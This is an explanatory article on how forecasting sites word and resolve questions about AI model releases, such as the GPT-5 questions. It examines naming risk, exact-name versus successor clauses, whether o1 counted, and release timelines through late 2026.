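# Model names and version numbers in AI forecasting questions

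## What a question about a named model asks

A forecasting question describes a possible future event, sets a deadline or a range of dates, and gives written rules for deciding the answer. People assign probabilities to the outcomes or bet on them. Many of these questions concern artificial intelligence, and some name a product that does not exist when the question opens, such as GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 or Claude 5. OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, released its language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. By the next day, the forecasting site Metaculus had a question about GPT-4's successor. H559's *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) drew about 1,200 forecasts and resolved to 7 August 2025.

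A company can skip a version number, start a new series or reuse an old name for a new model without warning forecasters. The resolver, which may be a person, a staff team or a voting body, then has to decide whether the product on sale is the one in the question. The written rules for that decision are called the resolution criteria. Naming risk is the chance that the company's choice of name makes the question resolve differently from the event its writer had in mind.

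For a Yes-or-No question the arithmetic is short:

P(Yes) = P(event) × P(name counts, given the event) + P(no event) × P(name counts, given no event)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that a new generation of model will arrive by the deadline and, if it does, a 10% chance that its name won't meet the question's criteria. Ignoring the chance that a lesser model gets the expected name, the right forecast is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, which is nine percentage points below the chance of arrival because of naming risk.

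### How five platforms pose and settle questions

Forecasters on Metaculus enter probabilities and do not place bets. They give a percentage on a Yes-or-No question, or spread probability over a range of dates on a "when" question, and can revise their forecasts until the question closes. Metaculus combines the forecasts into a median that gives recent ones more weight, and only its administrators can resolve a question. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, scoring starts from ln(p), the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that happened. This is zero when p is 100% and falls without limit as p approaches zero, so a confident mistake loses far more points than a confident success earns. One of the site's scores rescales the logarithm so that a forecast of 50% earns 0 and a perfect one earns 100. A forecast of 99% then earns +99 if the question resolves Yes and −564 if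 it resolves No. A forecaster who predicted the technology exactly but was 99% sure of the wrong label also gets −564. The site averages scores over the life of the question, so a late revision recovers only some of the lost points.

Manifold uses play money called mana. According to its FAQ, new users start with 1,000 mana and buy shares in the outcomes. Each correct share pays one mana when the question resolves, so a price of 0.75 can be read as a 75% probability. Anyone can write a question. Whoever writes it also resolves it and may use personal judgement, though moderators overturn a resolution in exceptional cases.

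A winning token on Polymarket redeems for $1 and a losing one becomes worthless. Kalshi also pays $1 for each winning contract, according to its *Market Settlement*. A price of 60 cents therefore implies a probability of roughly 60%. The two platforms differ in who decides the outcome. On Polymarket, anyone can post a bond, typically $750, and propose an outcome, which stands unless somebody disputes it within two hours. Repeated disputes end in a vote by holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency token. Kalshi decides outcomes itself, using each contract's terms and the information source they specify, according to its *Market Outcomes*. It also notifies the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, when it lists a contract, as in its *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2022) for a contract on student debt forgiveness.

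The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a programme of the US research organisation RAND, worked more like Metaculus. It has ended, but a read-only archive remains. It was previously INFER, at the University of Maryland, and before that Foretell, at Georgetown University. In total, 3,433 people made about 200,000 forecasts on 409 questions. Participants gave a probability and a written reason, and the site at first averaged the probabilities into a crowd forecast. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) gave the team "sole discretion" over a question's answer. Scores were based on the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), where lower is better. The leaderboards ranked people by how their scores compared with the crowd's.

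Most of these sites resolve a question by its written text rather than by what its writer intended. Polymarket tells traders to read the rules before trading, because a market's title only describes the question and the rules determine how it resolves. Metaculus likens resolution criteria to a legal contract and follows the written text whenever it can. Its administrators can also annul a question, so that no forecast counts, when the facts are clear but "a key assumption of the question was overturned". A company that dropped its version numbers altogether might well overturn such an assumption. Manifold's staff and moderators can similarly cancel a market and return the mana. Cancellation spares forecasters an arbitrary loss, but it also denies them credit for whatever they got right.

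### The four clauses of RAND's 2023 question

In 2023, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, then called INFER, asked whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 to the general public that year. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", the type of language model that OpenAI had been numbering since 2018. The criteria for the question, *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model*, have four parts in three sentences.

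The name clause, which specifies which product names count, is "a fifth generation GPT (i.e., GPT-5)". The "i.e." equates a description with a label, but the two could have differed. If OpenAI had put the label GPT-5 on a modest improvement, a resolver would have had to choose between the number in the product's name and the word "generation".

The question had a successor clause for the opposite case, a real new generation with an unexpected name. The next GPT was expected to be GPT-5, but a model under another name "must be the successor to GPT-4". This removes much of the naming risk but requires judgement, because the criteria include no test for whether a model is a successor. That judgement could rest on OpenAI's own description of the model, a much larger training run or a jump in test scores, and these might not agree. Even the fallback refers to "the new GPT", so it is unclear what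 would happen if OpenAI's next major model did not have GPT in its name.

An exclusion clause rules out particular alternatives. In this question, it is the phrase "as opposed to an update (e.g., GPT-4.5)". The writers had seen GPT-3.5 and correctly guessed that OpenAI might release another half-numbered version. The clause became relevant on 6 November 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, according to endoflife.date, a public list of software release dates that readers can help correct. GPT-4 Turbo kept the number 4, so it is easy to classify as an update. A bigger improvement with a less clear name would have been harder to classify, because one example does not show where updates stop and successors begin.

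The last clause, on availability, defines how public a release must be. Anyone had to be able to use the model, "whether for free or through a paid subscription", so a demonstration or a trial for selected partners would not have counted. The wording is clearer than most, but it leaves a small gap around OpenAI's API, the interface through which developers' own programs call a model. OpenAI charges for the API by the amount of text processed, which is neither free nor a subscription. GPT-4.1 reached the API in April 2025 and ChatGPT only on 14 May. If a question about its release had used this clause with a deadline of 30 April, the answer would have depended on whether API access counted.

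The clause matters more when a model is released in stages. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). By the following week, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* described the model as available in the company's work product, coding tool and API. The launch day would not have counted under the 2023 wording, but it would have under a clause that required only an announcement.

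None of this was tested in 2023, because the year ended without a GPT-5 and the question resolved as "Did not happen". The final crowd forecast was 2%.

### Why a name looked like a safe anchor

The forecasters on that question focused on timing. One of them, with the username ctsats, listed the earlier releases in a rationale on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site: GPT-1 in June 2018, GPT-2 in February 2019, GPT-3 in June 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The numbers had come in order without skipping a whole number, and forecasters could treat each model as a marked improvement on the last. Asking about "GPT-5" was a short way to ask about the next big advance, and the answer was easier to check than it would have been under any definition of a big advance.

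OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the name in the same way. *INFER forecasters* (Frick, 2023) reports that he told Congress in May 2023, "We are not currently training what will be GPT-5", so the model had a name before its training began. Altman added that the company had no plans to start in the next six months. The forecaster ctsats pointed out that GPT-4 had taken seven months from the end of training to its release. At that pace, a model released in December 2023 would have had to finish training by about the end of May. When Frick wrote, the crowd's forecast was 4% and ctsats's was 1%. Both forecasts were sound, and neither required a view about what OpenAI would call its products.

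The same timeline includes one irregularity, GPT-3.5, released in March 2022. Without it, the gaps between releases are roughly 8, 16 and 33 months, about doubling each time, which suggests a very long wait for GPT-5. With it, the gaps are 8, 16, 21 and 12 months, and the latest is shorter than the two before it. The two series differ only in whether GPT-3.5 counts as a step. With so few releases, a forecaster who extrapolated the trend was relying on OpenAI's numbering. In early 2023 that seemed reasonable, since GPT-3.5 had come out between GPT-3 and GPT-4, as its number implied, and GPT-4 had followed it within a year.

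### What a model name can refer to

The early GPT names seemed to need little interpretation. Current names can refer to at least four kinds of thing, and a question may resolve differently depending on which one the resolver has in mind.

In the narrowest sense, a model is a set of weights, the numbers that it acquires in training and that determine how it responds. Researchers often use the word this way. But names do not correspond one to one with weights. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe o3-pro, launched in June 2025, as using the same underlying model as o3 and allowing it to think for longer, so one model had two names. The same notes record that OpenAI withdrew a new snapshot of o4-mini a few days earlier. A snapshot is one fixed version of the weights under a broader product name, and the name users saw, "o4-mini", stayed the same throughout.

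A name can also refer to a product, meaning whatever customers get when they choose it from a menu. When GPT-5 launched in ChatGPT, OpenAI described it as a "single auto-switching system". A router could send a request to one model or another. Someone who asks what "GPT-5" can do may be asking about one of those models or about the whole system.

A model name can also refer to a family. GPT-5.6 was three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, with different balances of power and performance, all of which opened to users on 9 July 2026, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026). No model in the list kept by endoflife.date is named simply GPT-5.6 or GPT-6, so a resolver who required the exact name would not yet count either as released.

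The added words mark tiers, which are positions in a price list that persist from one version to the next. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Astra is the model for the hardest projects and Sol is the efficient one for everyday work. A new version may not be released in every tier. GPT-6.1 came out as Sol and later as Terra, but the list shows no GPT-6.1 Astra, so *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives GPT-6 Astra as the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. A bet that "GPT-6.1" would beat the best existing model would have been a bet on a model from a lower tier. Anthropic uses "Mythos-class" as the name of a tier. In June 2026 it offered one underlying model of that class under two product names, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of approved users.

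RAND's question mixes these senses, which did no harm because hardly anyone needed to separate them in 2023. "Fifth generation" suggests a family, while something anyone can access through a subscription is a product.

### Releases from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2

Most of the OpenAI dates below come from endoflife.date, which tracks stable models in the API. It leaves out previews, including GPT-4.5 and o1-preview, which both appeared between GPT-4o and GPT-5. It lists o3-pro under 16 April 2025, the launch date of o3, but the 10 June date in OpenAI's own notes is better. The Claude dates come from Anthropic.

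| Date | Company | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 |
| 6 November 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4o |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI | o1 |
| 31 January 2025 | OpenAI | o3-mini |
| 14 April 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-4.1 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini |
| 10 June 2025 | OpenAI | o3-pro |
| 5 August 2025 | OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b |
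| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 |
| 12 November 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.1 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview |
| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra |
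| 22 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol, Luna |
| 29 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| 26 October 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, Sol |

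## Exact name or recognised successor: the GPT-5 questions

During 2024, forecasters had growing reason to doubt that OpenAI's next big model would be called GPT-5. In a March 2024 interview quoted in Nolan (2025), *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI’s much-anticipated GPT-5*, Altman spoke of "a GPT-5-like model called that, or not called that". In May, a slide at a demonstration in Paris suggested that the company might drop its usual numbering, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's GPT-4 successor might not be GPT-5*. In September, OpenAI's Japanese office announced a model called "GPT Next". OpenAI then said this was only a placeholder, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says "GPT Next" timelines shared by OpenAI officials are just placeholders*.

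People who wrote questions about GPT-5 had two ways to deal with this. Under an exact-name test, a release counts if and only if the company gives it the stated name. Under a successor test, a release counts if it stands in a stated relation to an earlier model, whatever its name. Many writers joined the two with an "or", so that a product could qualify by either route. The chance of a Yes is then

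P(Yes) = P(a model named GPT-5) + P(no model named GPT-5) × P(resolver accepts another model, given no GPT-5)

An exact-name question has only the first term. If two questions share a deadline and differ only in this clause, their prices should differ by the second term, which requires forecasting the resolver's judgement as well as OpenAI's plans.

### The case for each test

An exact name is easy to check against the company's public announcement, which people betting on opposite sides will nearly always read the same way. Manifold's *GPT-5 launches before July 31, 2025?* (2025) had a one-sentence rule, under which it would resolve Yes only if OpenAI officially released GPT-5 on or before that date. The market resolved No on 2 August, five days before GPT-5 came out. By then OpenAI had released o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, but nobody had to decide whether any of them was important enough to count.

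Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be released before Jan 2026?* belonged to a series of questions with monthly deadlines and identical rules. The rules required GPT-5 to be available to any paying consumer, or free to anyone, in at least four of nine listed countries. A smaller version released ahead of the full model did not count, and the rules had no successor clause. The first fifteen questions, with deadlines from the start of February 2024 to the start of April 2025, all resolved No, and the release of o1 in December 2024 did not affect their resolution.

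Few people care about the label itself. Someone who used the arrival of GPT-5 as a stand-in for AI's next big step would have got the answer August 2025. By OpenAI's own account, "a new level of AI capability" had arrived nearly eleven months earlier, on 12 September 2024, with o1-preview. A successor test is meant for this reader. It also makes it harder for the company to turn a Yes into a No by renaming the model in the week before launch. But the reader can't be certain how a resolver will apply the test.

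### Matching a string of characters

Some question writers treat names so literally that they ask only whether a model's name contains a certain string of characters. Manifold's *Will OpenAI announce a model with a name containing the string "GPT-4b"* would resolve Yes on any such model, regardless of capitalization, even if OpenAI announced it but never released it.

In January 2025 the same page listed prices for two related questions. Traders gave a 14% chance that OpenAI would change its naming scheme with the successor to GPT-4, and only a 32% chance that the name of OpenAI's "fifth major model iteration" would contain the string "GPT-5". An 86% chance of keeping the naming scheme would seem to make a name containing "GPT-5" much more likely than 32%. Small play-money markets are often inconsistent, but both prices make sense if traders thought the fifth major iteration could turn out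 to be something other than GPT-5, such as o1 or a GPT-4.5. Although the string was clear, the question's wording left it unclear which model would count as the fifth major iteration.

A string test also has to specify whether a model's name must match the string exactly or only contain it. Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a new GPT-5 model before March 31, 2026?* counted any new model with "GPT-5" in its official name, but not minor updates to existing models. It resolved Yes on 6 February 2026, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a model called GPT-5o in 2026?* is closer to an exact match, and a commenter pointed out that GPT-5.5 would not count. Requiring an exact match can be stricter than people intend, as with GPT-6 Astra, while accepting any name that contains the string can be too loose, since it admits even the smallest and cheapest variant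 in a family.

Even a question about a single letter can need clarification. Manifold's *When will OpenAI release its first model with "X" in the name?* required the letter to be in the official name, not just a codename. In July 2025 its writer added that an X inside a longer word would count, as in a hypothetical "Xeno-1". The question also needs a rule about capitals to settle whether a lower-case x counts, like the one in GPT-5.3-Codex. The GPT-4b question included such a rule.

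### What makes a model a successor

A successor test has to specify how the new model must relate to the old one. Polymarket did this by analogy in a market with about $572,000 in trading, whose rules are given in Orrery's *GPT-5 announced in Q4 2024?*, a copy of the Polymarket page. For a Yes, OpenAI had to announce the "completion" of GPT-5 between 1 October and 31 December 2024. The product could either be named GPT-5 or succeed GPT-4 "in the way that" GPT-4 had succeeded GPT-3. The rules excluded "GPT-4.5 or such products". They accepted only official communications from OpenAI as grounds for a Yes, so an interview with Altman would not count.

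The analogy with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 covers names nobody has thought of yet, and most traders in 2024 remembered that step. But GPT-4 had the next whole number, belonged to the same series, was much more capable and took over as OpenAI's main general-purpose model. The rules don't say how many of these features a successor needs.

Polymarket later changed the wording. In a market on a release by 31 July 2025, which had about $2 million in trading, the product had to be one that "is recognized as a successor to GPT-4", according to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket data. The rules gave "ChatGPT-5o" as an example of a name that would count. They also required public access, for which an open beta or open waiting list was enough, and added "a consensus of credible reporting" as a source alongside OpenAI's statements. It is easier to document that a model is recognized as a successor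 than that it is one, because a resolver can collect statements instead of comparing models. It is still unclear whose recognition counts if OpenAI and the press disagree.

Manifold's *When will GPT 5 be released?* had one option for each month, and only one could resolve Yes. When a trader asked what would happen if the next model was called "GPT-Orion", the market's writer adopted a rule from an older Manifold question. A flagship model with a different kind of name would count as GPT-5 only if it was clear that OpenAI would never release a model called GPT-5. A model that kept to the numbering, such as GPT-4.5, would not count.

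This rule avoids any comparison of capabilities, and a resolver can usually apply it by reading what the company says about its plans. Its weakness is that the company may not make those plans clear until long after the launch. If OpenAI had launched "Orion" in March and confirmed only in September that there would be no GPT-5, the market would have had to pay out on March after traders had spent six months betting on later months.

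The writer of Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5* noted that Altman wasn't sure about the name. A model under another name would count only if Altman or OpenAI made it clear that this was the model everyone had expected to be GPT-5. A doubtful case would therefore count as No, whereas under Polymarket's analogy either side could claim the better reading.

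Two other Manifold writers tried to identify the model without relying on what OpenAI would say at launch. In *Will Claude 3.5 Opus have a higher Chat Arena Elo than GPT-5?*, a renamed model would count if it appeared to be the one OpenAI had mentioned in a 2024 blog post about training its next frontier model. *Will we find out by 2026 that OpenAI abandoned an attempt* to train GPT-5 defined the model by size, as "a scaled up version of GPT-4". A model with a codename would count if OpenAI mentioned that it had many more parameters and if it was the one people would have expected to be GPT-5.

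Both definitions are attractive because a model's training history and size don't change with its name, but outsiders can seldom see either. One commenter on the second market asked how anybody would know that a given training run was "for GPT-5". Another wrote that the run behind GPT-4.5 had been under way in 2023. That would make GPT-4.5 a serious candidate for the scaled-up GPT-4, although Polymarket's rules excluded it by name. The writer of at least one Manifold market gave up on a definition and promised to poll users if there were reasonable doubts about a "GPT-5 with a different name".

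By 2026 some question writers let the company decide which models counted. The rules of Manifold's *Will OpenAI announce a new GPT-5-level model before 1 July 2026?* define a "GPT-5-level" model as one that OpenAI officially places in the GPT-5 family or a later generation, although the title seems to be about capability. This successor test is almost as easy to check as an exact name, and it gives the company almost as much control over how the question resolves.

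### Whether o1 counted

OpenAI's o1 was the first serious test of these clauses. It is a reasoning model, trained to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024 and the full version on 5 December. On 20 December it announced a stronger reasoning model, o3, as reported in *OpenAI announces new o3 model* (2024). Both December dates fell within the window of Polymarket's fourth-quarter market, which still resolved No.

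The argument for a Yes runs as follows:

1. GPT-4 was the successor to GPT-3 because it was a large step up in capability.
2. o1 was a step of similar size beyond GPT-4 and its updates.
3. The successor clause applies to products under any name, so it doesn't matter that "GPT" is missing from this one.
4. o1 was not "GPT-4.5 or such", because OpenAI presented it as the start of a new series and not as an update.
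5. OpenAI announced the finished o1 in its own official communications, inside the window.

Good evidence supports the second premise. *Introducing OpenAI o1‑preview* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that GPT-4o solved 13% of the problems in a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad, while the reasoning model scored 83%. The new models also reached the 89th percentile in programming contests on Codeforces. OpenAI wrote that the advance justified "resetting the counter back to 1", a very plain way to say that a new generation had begun. M.G. Siegler records that Bob McGrew, then OpenAI's head of research, admitted "we're terrible at naming" and hoped that the name would be a first step towards saner ones. Efrati's news article *Goodbye, GPT. Hello, Reasoning ‘O’* put the idea of a change of main line in its headline.

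The third and fourth premises follow fairly directly from the rules. The fifth needs some care, because the preview had come out in the previous quarter. Orrery shows that Polymarket had a separate third-quarter market with the same successor clause, so anyone who thought the preview was enough should have claimed a Yes there. The fourth-quarter rules also allowed an immediate No if OpenAI had completed GPT-5 before October. A supporter of the Yes case therefore has to treat the preview as unfinished, which is reasonable, since OpenAI called it an "early model" and said a further update was in development.

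The first premise is the weak point because it considers only one feature of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-4 also became OpenAI's main general-purpose model, whereas o1 was a specialist. The o1 preview couldn't browse the web or accept uploaded files, and OpenAI said that GPT-4o would be more capable "for many common cases" in the near term. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it planned to keep developing GPT models "in addition to the new OpenAI o1 series". So the official source required for a Yes described o1 as a second product line alongside the GPT models.

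Altman's public comments support the same conclusion, though less clearly than the news reports implied. On 31 October 2024, OpenAI's leaders took questions on Reddit, and Neowin's *Sam Altman and OpenAI executives outline future plans in Reddit AMA* reproduces many of the answers. Someone asked when "ChatGPT-5 or its equivalent" would come out. Altman replied that there were "very good releases" coming later that year, but "nothing that we are going to call GPT-5". NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says new AI model is taking a while* reported this to mean that GPT-5 probably wouldn't arrive in 2024. But the user had also asked about an equivalent, and Altman's answer dealt only with the name. A trader who wanted a Yes could have argued that the "very good releases" were the equivalent.

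Another answer from that session is harder to dismiss. Asked why GPT-5 was taking so long, Altman said the company was prioritising "o1 and its successors", which only makes sense if GPT-5 was a different product, to be released later. Polymarket's rules barred such remarks as grounds for a Yes, but a resolver could still use one to understand why the answer was No.

Once Altman had used the Reddit session to rule out the name for the rest of the year, the first term in the formula above was close to zero. A Yes share was then almost entirely a bet that the resolver would accept a model with another name. A price of three cents, for instance, would have implied roughly a 3% chance of that, and would have been little evidence about the pace of AI.

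The case for o3 was stronger on capability but weaker otherwise, because its obvious predecessor was o1 rather than GPT-4. OpenAI also did not release it generally until April 2025, so it was debatable whether the December announcement described a completed product.

On balance, No was the better reading. "In the way that" requires two relationships to be similar, and o1's matched the earlier one in the size of the improvement but not in the model's role or place in the series. Still, the clause was vague enough that a trader could have made a plausible case for Yes, whereas the Manifold wordings left less room for dispute.

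| Wording | Another name counts if | Does o1 count? |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, monthly series | Never | No |
| Polymarket, late 2024 | The model succeeds GPT-4 as GPT-4 succeeded GPT-3 | Arguable, but the market resolved No |
| Polymarket, 2025 | People recognise the model as such a successor | Arguable, with press opinion as evidence |
| Manifold, exact month | It is clear that no GPT-5 will follow | No, because OpenAI planned more GPT models |
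| Manifold, "expected" model | OpenAI makes clear that it is the model people expected | No, because OpenAI said nothing of the kind |
| Manifold, scaled-up GPT-4 | It has many more parameters and people would have expected the name GPT-5 | Probably not, because OpenAI credited o1's gains to reasoning |

Traders seem to have agreed that o1 did not count. In September 2024, somebody asked on the "expected" market, "Does o1-preview count?" The option for a release before October stood at 2%, but it would have been near 100% if people had thought the answer was yes. In mid-December, after the full o1 had come out, Manifold showed a 2% chance that GPT-5 would be released before 2025.

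Manifold's *Which model will OpenAI announce first, GPT-5 or Strawberry?* caused confusion over its deadline rather than its model names. Its writer assumed from the start that GPT-5 and Strawberry, the codename for what became o1, were two models, but the rules said the market would resolve 50/50 if they proved to be the same. The rules also said that a change of name would make no difference as long as the models were clearly the ones described. After o1-preview appeared, a trader asked for a payout because Strawberry had plainly come first. The writer answered that GPT-5 also had to be announced before March 2025, or the market would be void. At least two traders had already pulled out over the criteria.

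### The roadmap of February 2025

Altman resolved most of the remaining uncertainty in a post on 12 February 2025, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) copied to a blog. OpenAI would next release GPT-4.5, "the model we called Orion internally", as its last model without a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes out. GPT-5 would follow as a system that combined many of the company's technologies, including o3, which OpenAI would "no longer ship" as "a standalone model". When asked for dates, Altman replied "weeks / months", presumably weeks for GPT-4.5 and months for GPT-5.

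This ended any case for o1 under the elimination rule, because a GPT-5 was now officially on its way. It also ruled out Orion, which The Decoder had described five months earlier as a potential successor to GPT-4. OpenAI could have sold Orion as GPT-5, and every exact-name question still open would have resolved months earlier with no difference in the technology. OpenAI named it GPT-4.5 instead, so the exclusion clauses applied to it.

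The roadmap also showed that the meaning of "GPT-5" had changed since 2023. Forecasters had then extrapolated from one large training run to the next, but the name now referred to a combination of the GPT series and the o-series. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, called the plan a retreat, and Nolan quotes his complaint that "pure scaling of data and compute didn't even get us to GPT-5". Even if Marcus was wrong about AI progress, a person who had bet in 2023 on a much bigger GPT-4 now had a bet on something else, although the question's title and rules were the same.

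On 4 April, after 51 days, OpenAI dropped part of the plan. Altman announced that it would release o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on their own, with GPT-5 to follow "in a few months". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delaying GPT-5 launch 'for a few months'* gives three reasons: OpenAI had found that it could make GPT-5 much better than planned, fitting everything together smoothly was harder than expected, and it needed more capacity for the likely demand. OpenAI released both models on 16 April.

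In February, anyone who had bet on a release of o3 by name had good reason to expect to lose, but by April that was no longer true. The reversal is also awkward for the elimination rule, which depends on the company's statements about what it will never release. If the February post had dropped the name GPT-5 instead of the separate release of o3, a resolver could reasonably have called that "clear" and counted another model, and the company could then have put a GPT-5 back on the schedule seven weeks later.

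### The release of GPT-5 and the path of the forecasts

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) described a rollout starting that day to free and paying ChatGPT users, with business and education customers to follow a week later. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 as the default for signed-in users. It had the right name and was the successor people had been waiting for, so the exact-name and successor tests gave the same answer, and distinguishing between them neither helped nor hurt forecasters.

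OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, a document on the models' design and safety, lists GPT-4o as the predecessor of GPT-5's fast model and o3 as the predecessor of its slower reasoning model. This supports the No on o1, since it places the o-series in a second line of models that led to GPT-5, and not as GPT-5 under another name. But it also means that GPT-5 was only partly the successor to GPT-4, because OpenAI presents its reasoning model as the successor to o3. A resolver at the end of 2024 had none of this information.

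The largest forecasting question on the subject was one H559 opened on Metaculus in March 2023. Just after the o3 announcement in December 2024, H559's page showed 996 forecasters and a median date of 5 July 2025. The middle half of the crowd's probability lay between 1 May and 30 September. If many forecasters had expected Metaculus to accept o1 or o3, they would have put their probability on an immediate resolution rather than on the following summer.

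The crowd's final median, from 1,229 forecasters, was 14 August 2025, a week after the actual release and 40 days later than the December median. The middle half of the distribution had shrunk from 152 days to 44, and ran from 30 July to 12 September. Manifold prices are available for some of the months in between, but they come from several markets with slightly different rules, so small differences mean little.

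| When | Where | Forecast for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024, after o1-preview | Manifold | 62% before March 2025 |
| Mid-December 2024, after the full o1 | Manifold | 15% before March 2025 |
| Late December 2024, after the o3 announcement | H559 | Median 5 July 2025 |
| Spring 2025 | Manifold | 29% in May, 10% in August |
| April 2025 | Manifold | 46% before August, 70% before September |
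| July 2025 | Manifold | 24% before August, 75% before September |
| August 2025, last forecast | H559 | Median 14 August 2025 |

The fall from 62% to 15% is the largest move in the table. Altman's October statement about the rest of the year and the passing of time could explain it without any change of opinion about whether o1 was GPT-5. Subtraction gives the chance of a release in August as 10% in spring, 24% in April and 51% in July. Both increases followed Altman's delay, which moved people's expectations from late spring to late summer.

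Metaculus also asked *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024), which attracted 113 forecasters. It resolved to the same hour on 7 August as H559's question because OpenAI announced the model and opened it to users at the same time. Another Metaculus question, *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025), opened two weeks after the roadmap and resolved Yes on 8 August.

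The word "announce" might have caused more trouble than the name. In the ordinary sense of the word, Altman had already announced GPT-5 on 12 February, when the roadmap said OpenAI would release it. H559's question resolved to the launch in August, so Metaculus evidently took "announce" to mean unveiling an actual product. Polymarket's 2024 rules had dealt with this ambiguity by requiring an official announcement of the model's "completion".

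Uncertainty about timing lowered the Metaculus community's score far more than uncertainty about naming did. The community averaged 7.0 over the 29 months of H559's question, on a baseline scale where a forecaster with no view about the date earns roughly 0. For most of that time, people agreed well enough about what would count as GPT-5 but had little idea when it would arrive.

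## Version numbers: half steps, skipped numbers and reversals

Many successor clauses rely on an analogy between one pair of version numbers and another, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The analogy depends on three assumptions: newer models get higher numbers, the company skips no numbers, and equal steps mean equal advances. Some questions depend on only some of these. A question about whether a model numbered 4.7 or higher will appear by September depends on the numbers rising over time. A question about when GPT-5 will appear depends on OpenAI using the number 5. A forecaster who extends the trend from GPT-3 and GPT-4 to GPT-5 also assumes that the steps are about the same size. OpenAI alone broke all three assumptions between December 2024 and April 2025.

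### What a half step measures

Writers of GPT-5 questions excluded GPT-4.5 because it would otherwise have qualified under a clause accepting successors. Polymarket likewise ruled out counting Gemini 2.5 as Gemini 3.0 or Grok 3.5 as Grok 4.

The exclusion clause assumes that a half number marks a smaller advance. That was true of GPT-4.5, but perhaps only because OpenAI chose the number after seeing the result. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) cites two former employees who said the company originally intended the model, codenamed Orion, to be GPT-5. It never showed the across-the-board improvement they expected of a GPT-5, and OpenAI appears to have given it a more modest number for that reason. The two sources are anonymous, but their account fits OpenAI's technical paper, which described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model", a line the company deleted hours later.

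The number also looks about right for the model's size. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, or individual weights. Kahn gives outside estimates of up to 1.8 trillion for GPT-4 and 4 or 5 trillion for GPT-4.5. On those guesses, GPT-4 was about ten times as large as GPT-3, and GPT-4.5 was between two and three times as large as GPT-4. Since AI companies scale models by multiplying their size, the fair comparison uses logarithms:

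ln(2.2) / ln(10.3) ≈ 0.34 and ln(2.8) / ln(10.3) ≈ 0.44

GPT-4.5 was thus between a third and nearly a half of the previous step.

If the former employees are right, OpenAI reserved the number 5 for a model that performed well enough. The name "GPT-5" would then indicate capability better than a label fixed in advance. But this practice also made GPT-5's release harder to forecast by estimating when OpenAI's next big training run would finish, because that run finished and OpenAI gave the product another number.

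Questions about GPT-4.5 itself had to define what counted as a half step. Polymarket asked whether OpenAI would make it available to the public by 28 February 2025, and the market drew $176,000 in trading. Under the rules, which Struct displays, the product had to be named GPT-4.5 or follow GPT-4 as GPT-3.5 had followed GPT-3. The answer would be No if GPT-5 came out first, which allowed for a skipped number. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan and told everyone else to wait until the following week. Anyone could buy the plan, and Yes last traded at 99.9 cents.

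Manifold's *When will OpenAI release GPT-4.5?* allowed minor variants such as "GPT4.5o". A product named Orion would also have counted, as long as OpenAI still referred to it as GPT-4.5 in its communications. All seven of the market's deadlines, from 1 March to 12 April, resolved Yes on 28 February. A Manifold question about the model's price, *How much will gpt-4.5 inference cost?*, was broader and would have counted "gpt-5", "gpt-4.25" or "gpt-next". It could still have resolved on Orion's price if OpenAI had sold the model as GPT-5, but that launch would not have counted for the release question.

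### GPT-4.1 after GPT-4.5

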